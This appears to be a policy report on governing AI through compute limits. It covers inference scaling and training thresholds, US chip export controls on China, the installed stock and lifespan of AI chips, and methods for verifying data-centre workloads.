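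Better training, more inference and human direction all contributed to the result, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much each did. The model was new and, according to OpenAI, much more capable than GPT-6 Astra, the company's leading public model at the time. Staff moved agents from other problems and passed useful ideas between groups. They also gave the agents a solution to a related problem, the Euler equations, which nearly 100 agents had found in about 50 hours.

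### Ord's argument about deployment

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, saw early that this kind of scaling could disrupt plans to govern AI through training compute. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), he argues that the consequences depend on whether companies use the extra inference to serve users or to train new models.

If developers spend this computing power on serving users, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP might use 10,000 times as much inference compute and perform like one trained with 10^27 FLOP. A training-compute threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP would miss this model.

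Stolen or published weights would also be worth somewhat less, since whoever used them would still have to pay for the inference. A new model would come into use more gradually, because a company that needs 100 times as much compute for each task can run only a hundredth as many copies on the same chips. Training works best with all the chips in one place, but companies can spread inference over many smaller sites, so governments that watch only the largest data centers would see less of the important computing.

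Ord makes an exception for people who need only a few answers. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon can afford to spend heavily on a few questions, so more models become dangerous in that person's hands. Inference scaling may therefore make stolen weights more valuable for the misuse that governments fear most.

In an earlier version, Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025), Ord wrote that scaling inference at deployment would "derail" governance by training thresholds. By October, Ord had changed this to "potentially undermine" and added "somewhat" to the claims about weights. Ord also added that governments need not abandon thresholds, because models with a lot of training compute benefit from extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable.

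### Inference inside training

Ord finds the results harder to predict if companies spend the extra inference on training. The simplest use is to have a reasoning model write proofs and programs, check them, and add the best ones to the next model's training data. This would mostly let companies go back to scaling up pretraining, which Ord thinks had slowed for lack of good text.

A more powerful version would repeat the process many times. DeepMind did this in 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go. The program started with a network that evaluated positions without looking ahead. DeepMind added a search that looked ahead by using the network thousands of times, which made the program play much better. The program then played 25,000 games against itself, and DeepMind trained the network to predict the moves chosen with the search, without doing the search. The improved network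 made the next search stronger, and DeepMind repeated the cycle.

After 72 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It stopped improving after 40 days, at a rating of 5,185, while the best humans were rated in the low 3,000s. Even without search, the final network played at a professional level.

A company could try the same with a language model by letting it reason at length, training a new model to give the same answers immediately, and repeating. Ord considers this a possible route to recursive self-improvement, but lists many ways it could stall. In the October version, he adds that no lab was known to have made it work for language models, and he changes the February version's "explosive growth" to "more rapid growth". Go also suits this method better than most work does, because its rules determine who won.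 If the method did work for language models, a company could make its internal models much stronger without anyone outside knowing.

### Testing the tenfold figure

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) replies to Ord using published test scores. Ruiloba Portilla wrote it as a fellow with MIRI's technical governance team, and it doesn't necessarily represent MIRI's views. It cites a tenfold "compute-equivalent gain", meaning that on some benchmarks a model without reasoning would need ten times as much training compute to match a similar model with reasoning.

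In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI plotted the scores of OpenAI's models against their pretraining compute and estimated from that how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it would have needed about nine times as much. Results on this test and two mathematics tests ranged from no gain to a hundredfold. Epoch AI had to guess which older model each reasoning model was built on, and about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

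Most of the gain from reasoning training requires extra computing power each time the model is used, not just during training. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord reanalyzed Epoch AI's data on two Claude models, assuming that Anthropic built the reasoning model from the other, and separated the improvement at a fixed answer length from the improvement that came with longer answers.

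| Test | Total gain, percentage points | At the same answer length | From longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

The longer answers took 10 to 30 times as much compute. Epoch AI had estimated the split at about half and half, but this overstated the importance of training because the non-thinking version of the reasoning model already wrote answers about twice as long as the older model's. Ord's percentages are also rough, since they come from only one pair of models.

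For a treaty, the tenfold figure means that a reasoning model trained with 10^24 FLOP could match an older kind of model trained with 10^25, at least in mathematics and science. Adding this gain to the sixfold yearly fall in compute needed for finished models would count much of it twice, because the estimates of that fall come partly from reasoning models.

### How far inference can replace training

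Ruiloba Portilla also estimated how much extra inference compute makes up for less training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens, while models with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. The post describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25-fold, but the two token counts differ only 14-fold.

Either number supports Ord's example, which assumed that using 10,000 times as much inference makes up for 1,000 times less training compute. At 25-fold, it makes up for about 700 times less, and at 14-fold, nearly 3,000 times less. The exchange may take even less compute, because a model trained with less compute usually has fewer parameters and so needs less for each token.

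The two differ on how far the trade can go. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stopped rising after a certain number of tokens in every period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given length. If that holds generally, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would stop improving long before it matched one trained with 10^27. But on most of the tests, newer models could use more tokens before their scores leveled off.

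Larger models gain more from extra thinking on some tasks, but not on all. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with about nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b, and on a scientific programming test it gained five times as much from each increase in thinking. On a test of customer-service tasks, the smaller model gained more.

The evidence for a ceiling comes from single runs of each benchmark, so it doesn't cover repeated attempts or thousands of agents working together, a large gap that Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges. Those methods work best when a computer can check the answer, as with a proof or a program. An attacker looking for software flaws can test each attempt quickly, whereas someone designing a pathogen would need a laboratory to test a design. Training thresholds may therefore be a worse guide to hacking ability than to biological risk.

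Ruiloba Portilla's findings on inference used within training were less reassuring. The cost of running a model at a given score fell by a median of 73-fold a year, far faster than the five- to tenfold in MIRI's study of catching up. The estimate is unstable, and a weighted average without one outlier gives 27-fold. Even so, companies can now generate training data much more cheaply, which repeated self-improvement would require. Ruiloba Portilla found no direct evidence that any company is improving its models this way.

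### What a cap on chips would hold back

A finished model runs on the same kinds of chips that trained it, so a cap on a company's total chips limits its inference as well:

copies × tokens per second per copy = (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilization) / (2 × parameters)

With 100,000 H100s at 20% utilization and a trillion-parameter model, the right side comes to 10 million tokens per second. If all 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents worked throughout, each generated about 41 tokens per second on average. The company could run about 240,000 agents at that pace. If each agent generated ten times as many tokens in the same time, the company could run only about 24,000.

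This limit is real but loose. It still allows the company to put all 240,000 agents on a single problem, 24 times as many as OpenAI used. It also loosens as better algorithms let the same chips run more copies.

The limit is tighter for small groups. On the same assumptions, and if the model fit in the chips' memory, the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored would need about two and a half years to generate as many tokens as the Navier–Stokes agents did. But they could match the token count of the smaller Euler effort in less than a week.

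| What the treaty limits | Effect on inference by finished models | Effect on inference inside training |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | none | depends on whether the rules count generated data |
| New chips per year | slows its growth | slows its growth |
| Total chips | caps the total | caps the total |
| Measured ability | works if the tests allow enough thinking | works once someone tests the new model |

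How the rules count compute matters most when training relies on inference. A company could spend 10^25 FLOP generating and checking data, then train a new model on the best of it with just under 10^24. A rule that counted only the last step would allow this. MIRI's draft separately caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, according to Ruiloba Portilla. That cap would restrict heavy reinforcement learning on existing models, but not how long a model that already reasons well can run.

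### Why a total cap also restricts ordinary use

Most AI compute already goes to running models. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a ratio of about one part training to four parts inference. If that is right, a treaty that halved a company's chips would cut its inference by more than a third even if it stopped training altogether. Freezing the number of chips would be less severe, but every new user and every longer answer would use some of that fixed supply. The limit would affect hospitals and programmers as well as anyone doing dangerous research.

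MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let people keep using existing models and would concentrate on stopping new training. MIRI acknowledges that this works only if governments act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run or can do much of the work of AI research. After that, a treaty would also have to control inference, which MIRI expects to "require more invasive measures". That point may be close, since Claude already leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work.

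Inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing in order to allow ordinary use while restricting the rest. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) separates measuring how much computation a job used from identifying what kind of job it was. Identifying the job is easier when inspectors only have to tell training from inference. In most large training runs, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, and the site's power use rises and falls with them. Inference doesn't produce this regular pattern because requests from users arrive irregularly.

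Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm that needs only a simple power meter outside the operator's control. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. An operator could blur the rhythm by varying the work in each step. The detector still caught the most effective version of this evasion within a day in 87% of cases, and in small experiments the evasion nearly doubled the compute needed for the same result. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data center. They also warn that large batches of ordinary inference can produce a similar rhythm, that batteries could smooth it away, and that the detector doesn't cover training without synchronized steps. Reinforcement learning may be harder to detect, since its chips need to exchange updates less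 often and much of the work is inference.

Closer measurements give better results but depend more on the operator's honesty. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of a single chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and then flagged anything that looked different. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trained a model while the inspector was making the original recording, the detector could learn to treat training as normal. Contaminating about 5% of one part of the recording hid one kind of training completely. Sensors built into the chips could reveal more, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) notes that the tamper-resistant hardware they would need doesn't exist yet.

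Power readings can't distinguish a customer's programming question from an agent doing banned AI research, because both are inference. An inspector would have to know who was using the model, how much compute each task received and perhaps what the model wrote. These records would expose private conversations and trade secrets, and a government running its own agents could falsify them. Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. He found none adequate against a technically advanced state running the models itself.

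## US chip export controls on China as a test of input limits

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, while knowledge of how to train models has crossed borders much more freely. No government has yet tried a treaty limit on AI hardware, so these controls are the closest existing test of limiting chips but not algorithms. By most estimates, the United States had five to ten times as much AI compute as China in late 2026, but the best Chinese models were still only months behind the best American ones.

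### Four years of changing rules

According to Egan, the US first controlled exports of chip-making equipment to China in 2019 and of AI chips in 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes the rules, has since tightened them several times and also loosened them.

| Date | What the US government did | What the step covered |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | began restricting exports of chip-making equipment | machines |
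| October 2022 | stopped sales of Nvidia's A100 and faster chips | chips and machines |
| October 2023 | stopped sales of the A800 and H800, Nvidia's substitutes for China | chips and machines |
| January 2025 | issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, but announced in May that it would not enforce it | chips and some model weights |
| April 2025 | stopped sales of the H20, a slower substitute | chips |
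| 2026 | licensed exports of the H200, an upgraded H100 | chips (loosened) |
| November 2026 | required licenses for chips that foreign data centers rent to Chinese companies, and tightened the rules on making chips for Chinese designers | chips, rented compute and chip manufacturing |

Nvidia designed new chips to fit each version of the rules. The October 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia made the H800, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed but has slower connections. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in the following year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk. After BIS extended the rule to such chips, Nvidia made the H20, which has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually fast memory. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better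 than an H100 for inference. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents when measured by arithmetic speed. A treaty that counted chips this way would also understate their value for inference.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they could not buy. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS now requires a license to supply chips to a data center, or a group of linked ones, that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". BIS scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is around 750 H100s. At 30% utilization, that many H100s could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in less than two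 months. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, so most of the rule's effects are still to come.

### The gap in compute

ChinaTalk estimated China's compute by adding up the chips from every known source, roughly to the end of 2025.

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
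| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

There are about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and the rest of the world has about six times as many as China, or ten times as many if rented chips don't count as Chinese. A companion article, ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*, estimates China's total from the computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. It also arrives at 2.8 million, but only by assuming 20% utilization across the whole fleet. At 40% utilization, the estimate would be 1.4 million.

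The highest recent estimate of the American advantage over China in total AI compute is about nine to one, from Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay for the research group Forethought. Parrack puts the ratio between one leading American lab and its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5. The writer Dan Wang gives a national ratio of about seven in *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency in November 2026. *Recursive Self-Denial*, from the consultancy Rhodium Group, projects a ratio of six or seven in 2027, comparing the chips installed in the United States with all those Chinese firms can use, including rented ones.

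Smuggling could change these ratios a lot. ChinaTalk raised its estimate of the 2025 total from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000 after news of an alleged plot by executives at the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. In December 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis reported that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis: US rule on Nov 19 closes remote-access loophole* (2026). At about a kilowatt per H100, that is at least 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than three times ChinaTalk's central estimate for smuggling. Some may have arrived after ChinaTalk's count.

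The controls on chipmaking machines seem to have held better than those on chips. More than half of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate is smuggled or rented, while Chinese factories still produce little by American standards. The Hudson Institute cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, will make 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI expects the gap in chip performance to last through the decade because Huawei can't use the manufacturing processes that pack circuits most densely. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking layers of circuits, but its first stacked AI chip is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia's.

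### What DeepSeek's training costs left out

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, and a month later R1, a reasoning model built on it. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1, released just over four months earlier. DeepSeek had reported that training V3 took 2.8 million H800 GPU-hours, worth about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The low cost alarmed investors and convinced many people that the chip controls had failed.

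The $5.6 million covered only V3's official training run. DeepSeek stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also excluded salaries and was based on a rental price for chips instead of what the company paid for them. These omissions are large, because AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The $294,000 that DeepSeek later reported for R1 was on top of V3's cost.

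V3 is also weak evidence about the later controls. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800s, less than 2% of the H800s China bought while they were legal.

DeepSeek did save compute, but not an extraordinary amount for a company catching up. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, assuming OpenAI built it on GPT-4o. According to SemiAnalysis, V3 matched GPT-4o about seven months after its release. If the compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold a year, as MIRI found in its catch-up study, matching a model seven months later should take 5 to 11 times less compute.

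### How many months behind

Most trackers compare open-weight models with closed ones, a reasonable substitute for comparing China with the United States because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. By that measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 95 days behind. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1's score and was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026.

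Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3 because 29 more days had passed. The lag is shortest on the day a model is released and grows until the next release, so an average over time is a better guide. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

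The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones, which developers can't prepare for as easily. Barry reports that the best open-weight model is 6–7 months behind in cybersecurity (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Wang estimates that American labs lead by 6–9 months overall.

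It is harder to tell whether the gap has grown since 2022. *How far behind is open-source AI?* shows it peaking at almost 10 months with DeepSeek V3 and later shrinking to between 2 and 3.5 months. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found the gap smallest in January 2025, around the release of R1. Neither includes private models or closed Chinese models, so the true gap between the countries could be larger or smaller than they suggest.

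### Why a large compute gap can produce a short lag

People who think the controls failed can point out that Chinese companies still match public American models within months, after four years of restrictions. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary, says $10 billion worth of restricted chips are in China despite the controls. According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance and make the United States lose its leverage. Chinese analysts quoted by Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, also expect demand for cheap AI services to speed up the shift to domestic chips. They concede, though, that the controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing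 power.

But a lag of months is about what a compute disadvantage of this size should produce when the frontier moves so quickly:

lag in years = log(R) / log(g)

R is how many times more compute the leader has, and g is how many times the leader's effective compute multiplies in a year. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold, g is 30. The lag is then 4.4 months using Parrack's figure of a 3.5-fold advantage for a leading American lab, and 7.8 months using the ninefold national advantage. Both are within the range the trackers found. The match is partly luck, because the growth rates are uncertain and the formula assumes equally good algorithms on both sides. Still, the short lag doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering.

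The same formula implies that tighter controls would add little time. In one of Rhodium Group's scenarios, strict enforcement against smuggling and renting and an end to H200 licenses double the 2027 compute gap from sixfold to twelvefold. At g = 30, that doubling adds about two and a half months.

Those who think the controls worked put more weight on how many AI systems each country can run. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares AI systems to remote employees whose number depends on the available compute. Even if Chinese models became as good as American ones, the United States could run about ten times as many copies, or nine times by Parrack's more recent estimate. Some of those copies would do AI research, and Parrack thinks a lab with 3.5 times the compute might do research about 1.9 times as fast, so the US advantage could grow as AI does more of the research.

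Chinese models also run on American chips in other countries, as Bresnick (2026) points out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*. This helps Chinese companies win users abroad, but it doesn't give China's own economy or military more compute. Anthropic's *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* calls the export controls "incredibly successful", though Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs and would benefit from tighter rules.

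### What else affected the outcome

China has less compute than the US partly because of the controls and partly because its companies spend less on chips. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* cites public reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and tentatively estimates that the controls make compute 60% more expensive in China. Together, these figures imply a 6.4-fold gap in compute (4 × 1.6), with the higher price accounting for a factor of only 1.6. Brookings also blames both limited capital and the controls, noting that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

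That calculation probably understates the controls' effect, since companies might spend more if they could buy the chips they wanted. Egan reports that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said the company's problem is chip bans, not money.

Chip purchases made before the rules took effect also made the controls look weaker than a well-enforced limit would be. Chinese companies bought nearly 200,000 A100s before the first rule and almost 240,000 A800s and H800s before the second. Whether or not the companies meant to stockpile, these purchases reduced the controls' effect, because developers have kept training frontier models on the same chips for about four years, according to IFP, an American think tank.

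Companies that couldn't buy more chips could rent them. King (2026) calculates in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's compute. ChinaTalk's estimate implies a similar 56%, although ChinaTalk thinks slow connections make the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs. In November 2026, the Commerce Department restricted trade with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

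Chinese labs also trained on the outputs of American models. Epoch AI thinks this could cut the compute they need several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Hardware limits can't prevent this, so any realistic estimate of their effect must include it.

### What carries over to a treaty

BIS took a year to ban the H800, another 18 months to ban the H20, and four years to restrict chip rental, even though it could change its rules without a foreign government's consent. Treaty members would probably move more slowly, so they would need to cover rented chips from the start and measure chips by memory as well as arithmetic. They would also have to deal with chips already smuggled, perhaps more than a million H100-equivalents, whose owners would have good reason not to declare them.

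A treaty could prevent some of the leaks. The United States imposed these controls without China's agreement, so the Chinese government had no obligation to stop smugglers or admit inspectors. A treaty would require it to do both, and the United States would have to accept the same inspections. Either government could still cheat, but a shared chip register would make large diversions easier to notice.

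The controls are much weaker evidence of how fast AI would advance under a treaty, because total compute kept growing in both countries. They put China at a disadvantage but didn't cap anyone's compute, and American companies kept releasing stronger models that others could learn from. If a treaty froze compute everywhere and algorithms still improved sixfold a year, effective compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 30-fold. A lab with 3.5 times less compute than the leader would then need more than eight months to reach the leader's current position, almost twice as long as now, and would have fewer new models to copy.

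A freeze at current levels would be hard to negotiate for the same reason that the Soviet Union rejected one in 1964. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten tighter trade restrictions to get a mutual agreement. Equal caps on total chips would be no easier to negotiate. With a nine-to-one lead in chips, the United States would have to give up eight of every nine to match China. A limit on the size of training runs, such as the 10^24 FLOP in MIRI's draft, could apply equally to both countries without either giving up chips, but the country with more chips could still run more experiments and more copies of its models.

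## Chips already installed and how long they last

If governments stopped all production of AI chips tomorrow, working chips would stay in use and companies would still install those already delivered. The installed stock would then stop growing, but it would shrink only as chips broke or their owners switched them off. Effective compute would keep rising, because algorithms improve much faster than chips go out of service.

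### Size and growth of the stock

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That was three times as many as a year earlier. Not all were running, because data centers take time to install new chips. About 16 million were in use if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. If production had stopped then, the compute in use would still have grown by 25–67% over the next few months.

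Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the total computing power of installed AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing power added each quarter has grown more slowly, at about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales were about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025 and 2.5 times that in 2026, the total at the end of 2026 would be about 53 million.

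Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, provides a rough check. In July 2026, more than 60 very large sites had a capacity of about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the deployed total. This implies a total of about 44 million, but some of those sites were still under construction, so the true July total may have been lower. About 50 million is a reasonable estimate for December 2026.

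That number could easily be wrong by a third. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a 90% range of about 1.5-fold in either direction, and a range that wide would put the total between 33 and 75 million. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which reports a lot about its sales, and least reliable for Amazon's own chips. They don't subtract chips no longer in use, though these are probably a small part of the total because it is growing so fast.

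There are fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents, because some chips count as more than one. One of Google's latest, for example, counts as 2.3. The unit compares chips by their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so it leaves out other improvements, such as faster memory. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute grew 2.6-fold.

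### Who owns the chips and who uses them

A few American companies own most of the stock of AI chips. The table combines estimates for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) with totals that Koopmanschap and Barten took from the same data.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
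| Other companies tracked by name, such as xAI | 1.4 million | 7% |
| Chinese companies, not counting smuggled chips | 1.1 million | 5–6% |
| Everyone else | 3.4 million | 17% |

Epoch AI found that the five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% to 71% in less than two years. This helps inspectors, who could reach most of that compute through five companies, all under one government.

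Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, based on customs records and estimates of China's own chip production. These shares reflect where the chips end up, regardless of who owns them.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips, and at the end of 2025 they used an estimated 15–20% of the compute then running. Together with xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta, they probably used less than half. Much of the rest went to choosing which posts and advertisements to show people, running smaller companies' models, and other work.

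A production halt would therefore not stop the leading developers from gaining compute. They could outbid other customers for existing chips, as Anthropic did in 2026 when it rented all of xAI's first Colossus site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If OpenAI and Anthropic raised their combined share of existing compute to half, they would have about three times as much as they do now, without any new chips. A treaty meant to hold each developer's compute constant would have to limit rentals as well as production.

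### Interruptions and permanent failures

The best-known failure data date from 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta traced 148 of them to faulty processors and 72 to the processors' high-bandwidth memory. The rest came from software bugs, network equipment and other causes.

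Because the chips work in step, a fault in one can stop them all until the operators restart from a saved copy. Restarting often clears the fault, and technicians can repair or replace many parts, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip is dead. Meta's paper lists what stopped the run but not how many chips were beyond repair.

If all 220 processor and memory faults had destroyed a chip, and the same rate had continued for a year, the loss would have been

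(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

That is probably too high an estimate of permanent losses, since some of those chips surely returned to service. But 54 days of data can't show how often chips fail in their fifth or sixth year.

A longer study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), has the same limitation, because most of the errors it covers are ones that chips recover from. It analyzed two and a half years of errors on Delta, an American research supercomputer with 1,056 A100s and H100s. Memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on each H100 as on each A100, though the H100's other critical parts were more reliable. The study projected that a larger cluster would need about 5% extra machines to cover for those out of service.

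Chips can also go out of use when a part around them fails, such as a circuit board, a power supply or a cooling pump. Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, ran for nearly seven years with 18,688 Nvidia processors. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) reports that its operators had to rework the processors' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once in that time. Such repairs would also keep old chips running under a production ban, unless the treaty restricted spare parts too.

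### Why a ban would make owners keep old chips

Today owners also retire chips that still work. Newer chips do more with the same electricity, so a company short of power can gain by replacing old ones. People disagree about how soon this happens, and therefore about how companies should account for their chips. Companies spread the cost of a chip over the years they expect to use it, so a longer assumed life makes current profits look better. A chip that costs $40,000 adds $10,000 to yearly costs over four years, or about $6,700 over six.

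In 2025, Google and Microsoft depreciated their servers over six years and Meta over five and a half. Amazon cut the period for some of its equipment from six years to five that year because AI technology was changing so quickly. The investor Michael Burry argued in November that two or three years was more realistic and that the large technology companies were overstating their profits by using longer periods. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciated chips over four to six years because the chips stayed useful that long, and that A100s from 2020 were still in heavy use.

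Events in 2026 favor the longer estimates. By May, the price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year, and the Colossus site that Anthropic rented dates from 2024. Epoch AI found that Nvidia's older generations tend to account for less than half of all Nvidia computing power about four years after their introduction. Their share falls because Nvidia sells so many newer chips, and the old ones may still be working.

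Burry's argument depends on better chips arriving, and a production ban would stop them from being made. If an H100 and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, a year of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour costs about $1,000. Rented at $2 an hour, the chip can earn $17,500 a year. The rent could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity, and under a ban it would more likely rise. Owners would keep running their chips until the chips broke, and would repair many that they would throw away today.

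The estimates above also imply that about 62% of the compute sold by the end of 2026 will be less than a year old at that point, and 87% will be less than two years old. Even if chips last only four years, few of these would reach the end of their lives in the first two years of a ban.

### How losses compare with better algorithms

Each year without new chips, effective compute changes by a factor of

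(1 − d) × g

where d is the share of chips lost and g is the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. Suppose that d is 9% and g is 3. Both are assumptions. The 9% treats every processor and memory fault in Meta's run as fatal, and the threefold gain is close to the estimates for pretraining alone but only half the estimate for the most capable finished models. Effective compute would then grow 0.91 × 3 = 2.7-fold a year, even though no factory was making chips. A year of losses would cancel only about one month of better algorithms.

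To keep effective compute flat, the loss rate would have to be 1 − 1/g.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Growth in effective compute at 9% loss | Loss rate that would stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 1.7-fold | 47% |
| 2.4-fold | 2.2-fold | 58% |
| 3-fold | 2.7-fold | 67% |
| 6-fold | 5.5-fold | 83% |

The 2.4-fold row shows roughly what would remain of a sixfold gain if a hardware freeze halved the pace of research. Even then, owners would have to lose 58% of their chips every year to cancel the gain. A loss rate of 67% would mean the average chip lasted about eleven months, and nobody in the accounting dispute suggests a lifespan that short.

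Chips may not fail at a constant percentage rate, because those of the same age could fail at about the same time. The next table compares a steady 9% loss with an extreme case in which every chip works for exactly six years after its sale. Both cases assume that production stops at the end of 2026 and efficiency triples each year.

| Years without new chips | Chips left, 9% lost a year | Effective compute | Chips left, six-year life | Effective compute |
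|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 2.7 times | nearly all | 3 times |
| 2 | 83% | 7 times | 99% | 9 times |
| 4 | 69% | 55 times | 87% | 71 times |
| 5 | 62% | 152 times | 62% | 151 times |
| 6 | 57% | 414 times | none | none |

If every chip lasted the same fixed time, a production halt would eventually end all AI computing, useful or dangerous, but effective compute would grow about 150-fold first. Real chips would fail at different ages, and their owners would repair them, so the end would come later and more gradually.

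A production halt would still slow the growth of effective compute substantially. If the stock of chips kept growing 2.6-fold a year and algorithms improved threefold a year, effective compute would grow almost eightfold a year. With no new chips, the same growth would take about two years, or longer if a shortage of compute also slowed research. That makes a halt worth having, but a treaty that needs a fixed ceiling must also cover existing chips.

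### Registering, gathering and destroying chips

A treaty would probably start by requiring owners to declare their chips. Scher and Thiergart describe a method that needs no new technology, in which inspectors visit each declared data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A chip could also prove its location remotely by exchanging signals with servers around the world, because the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. This requires a secret key inside the chip that its owner can't extract, and existing chips might need an extra processor to hold it.

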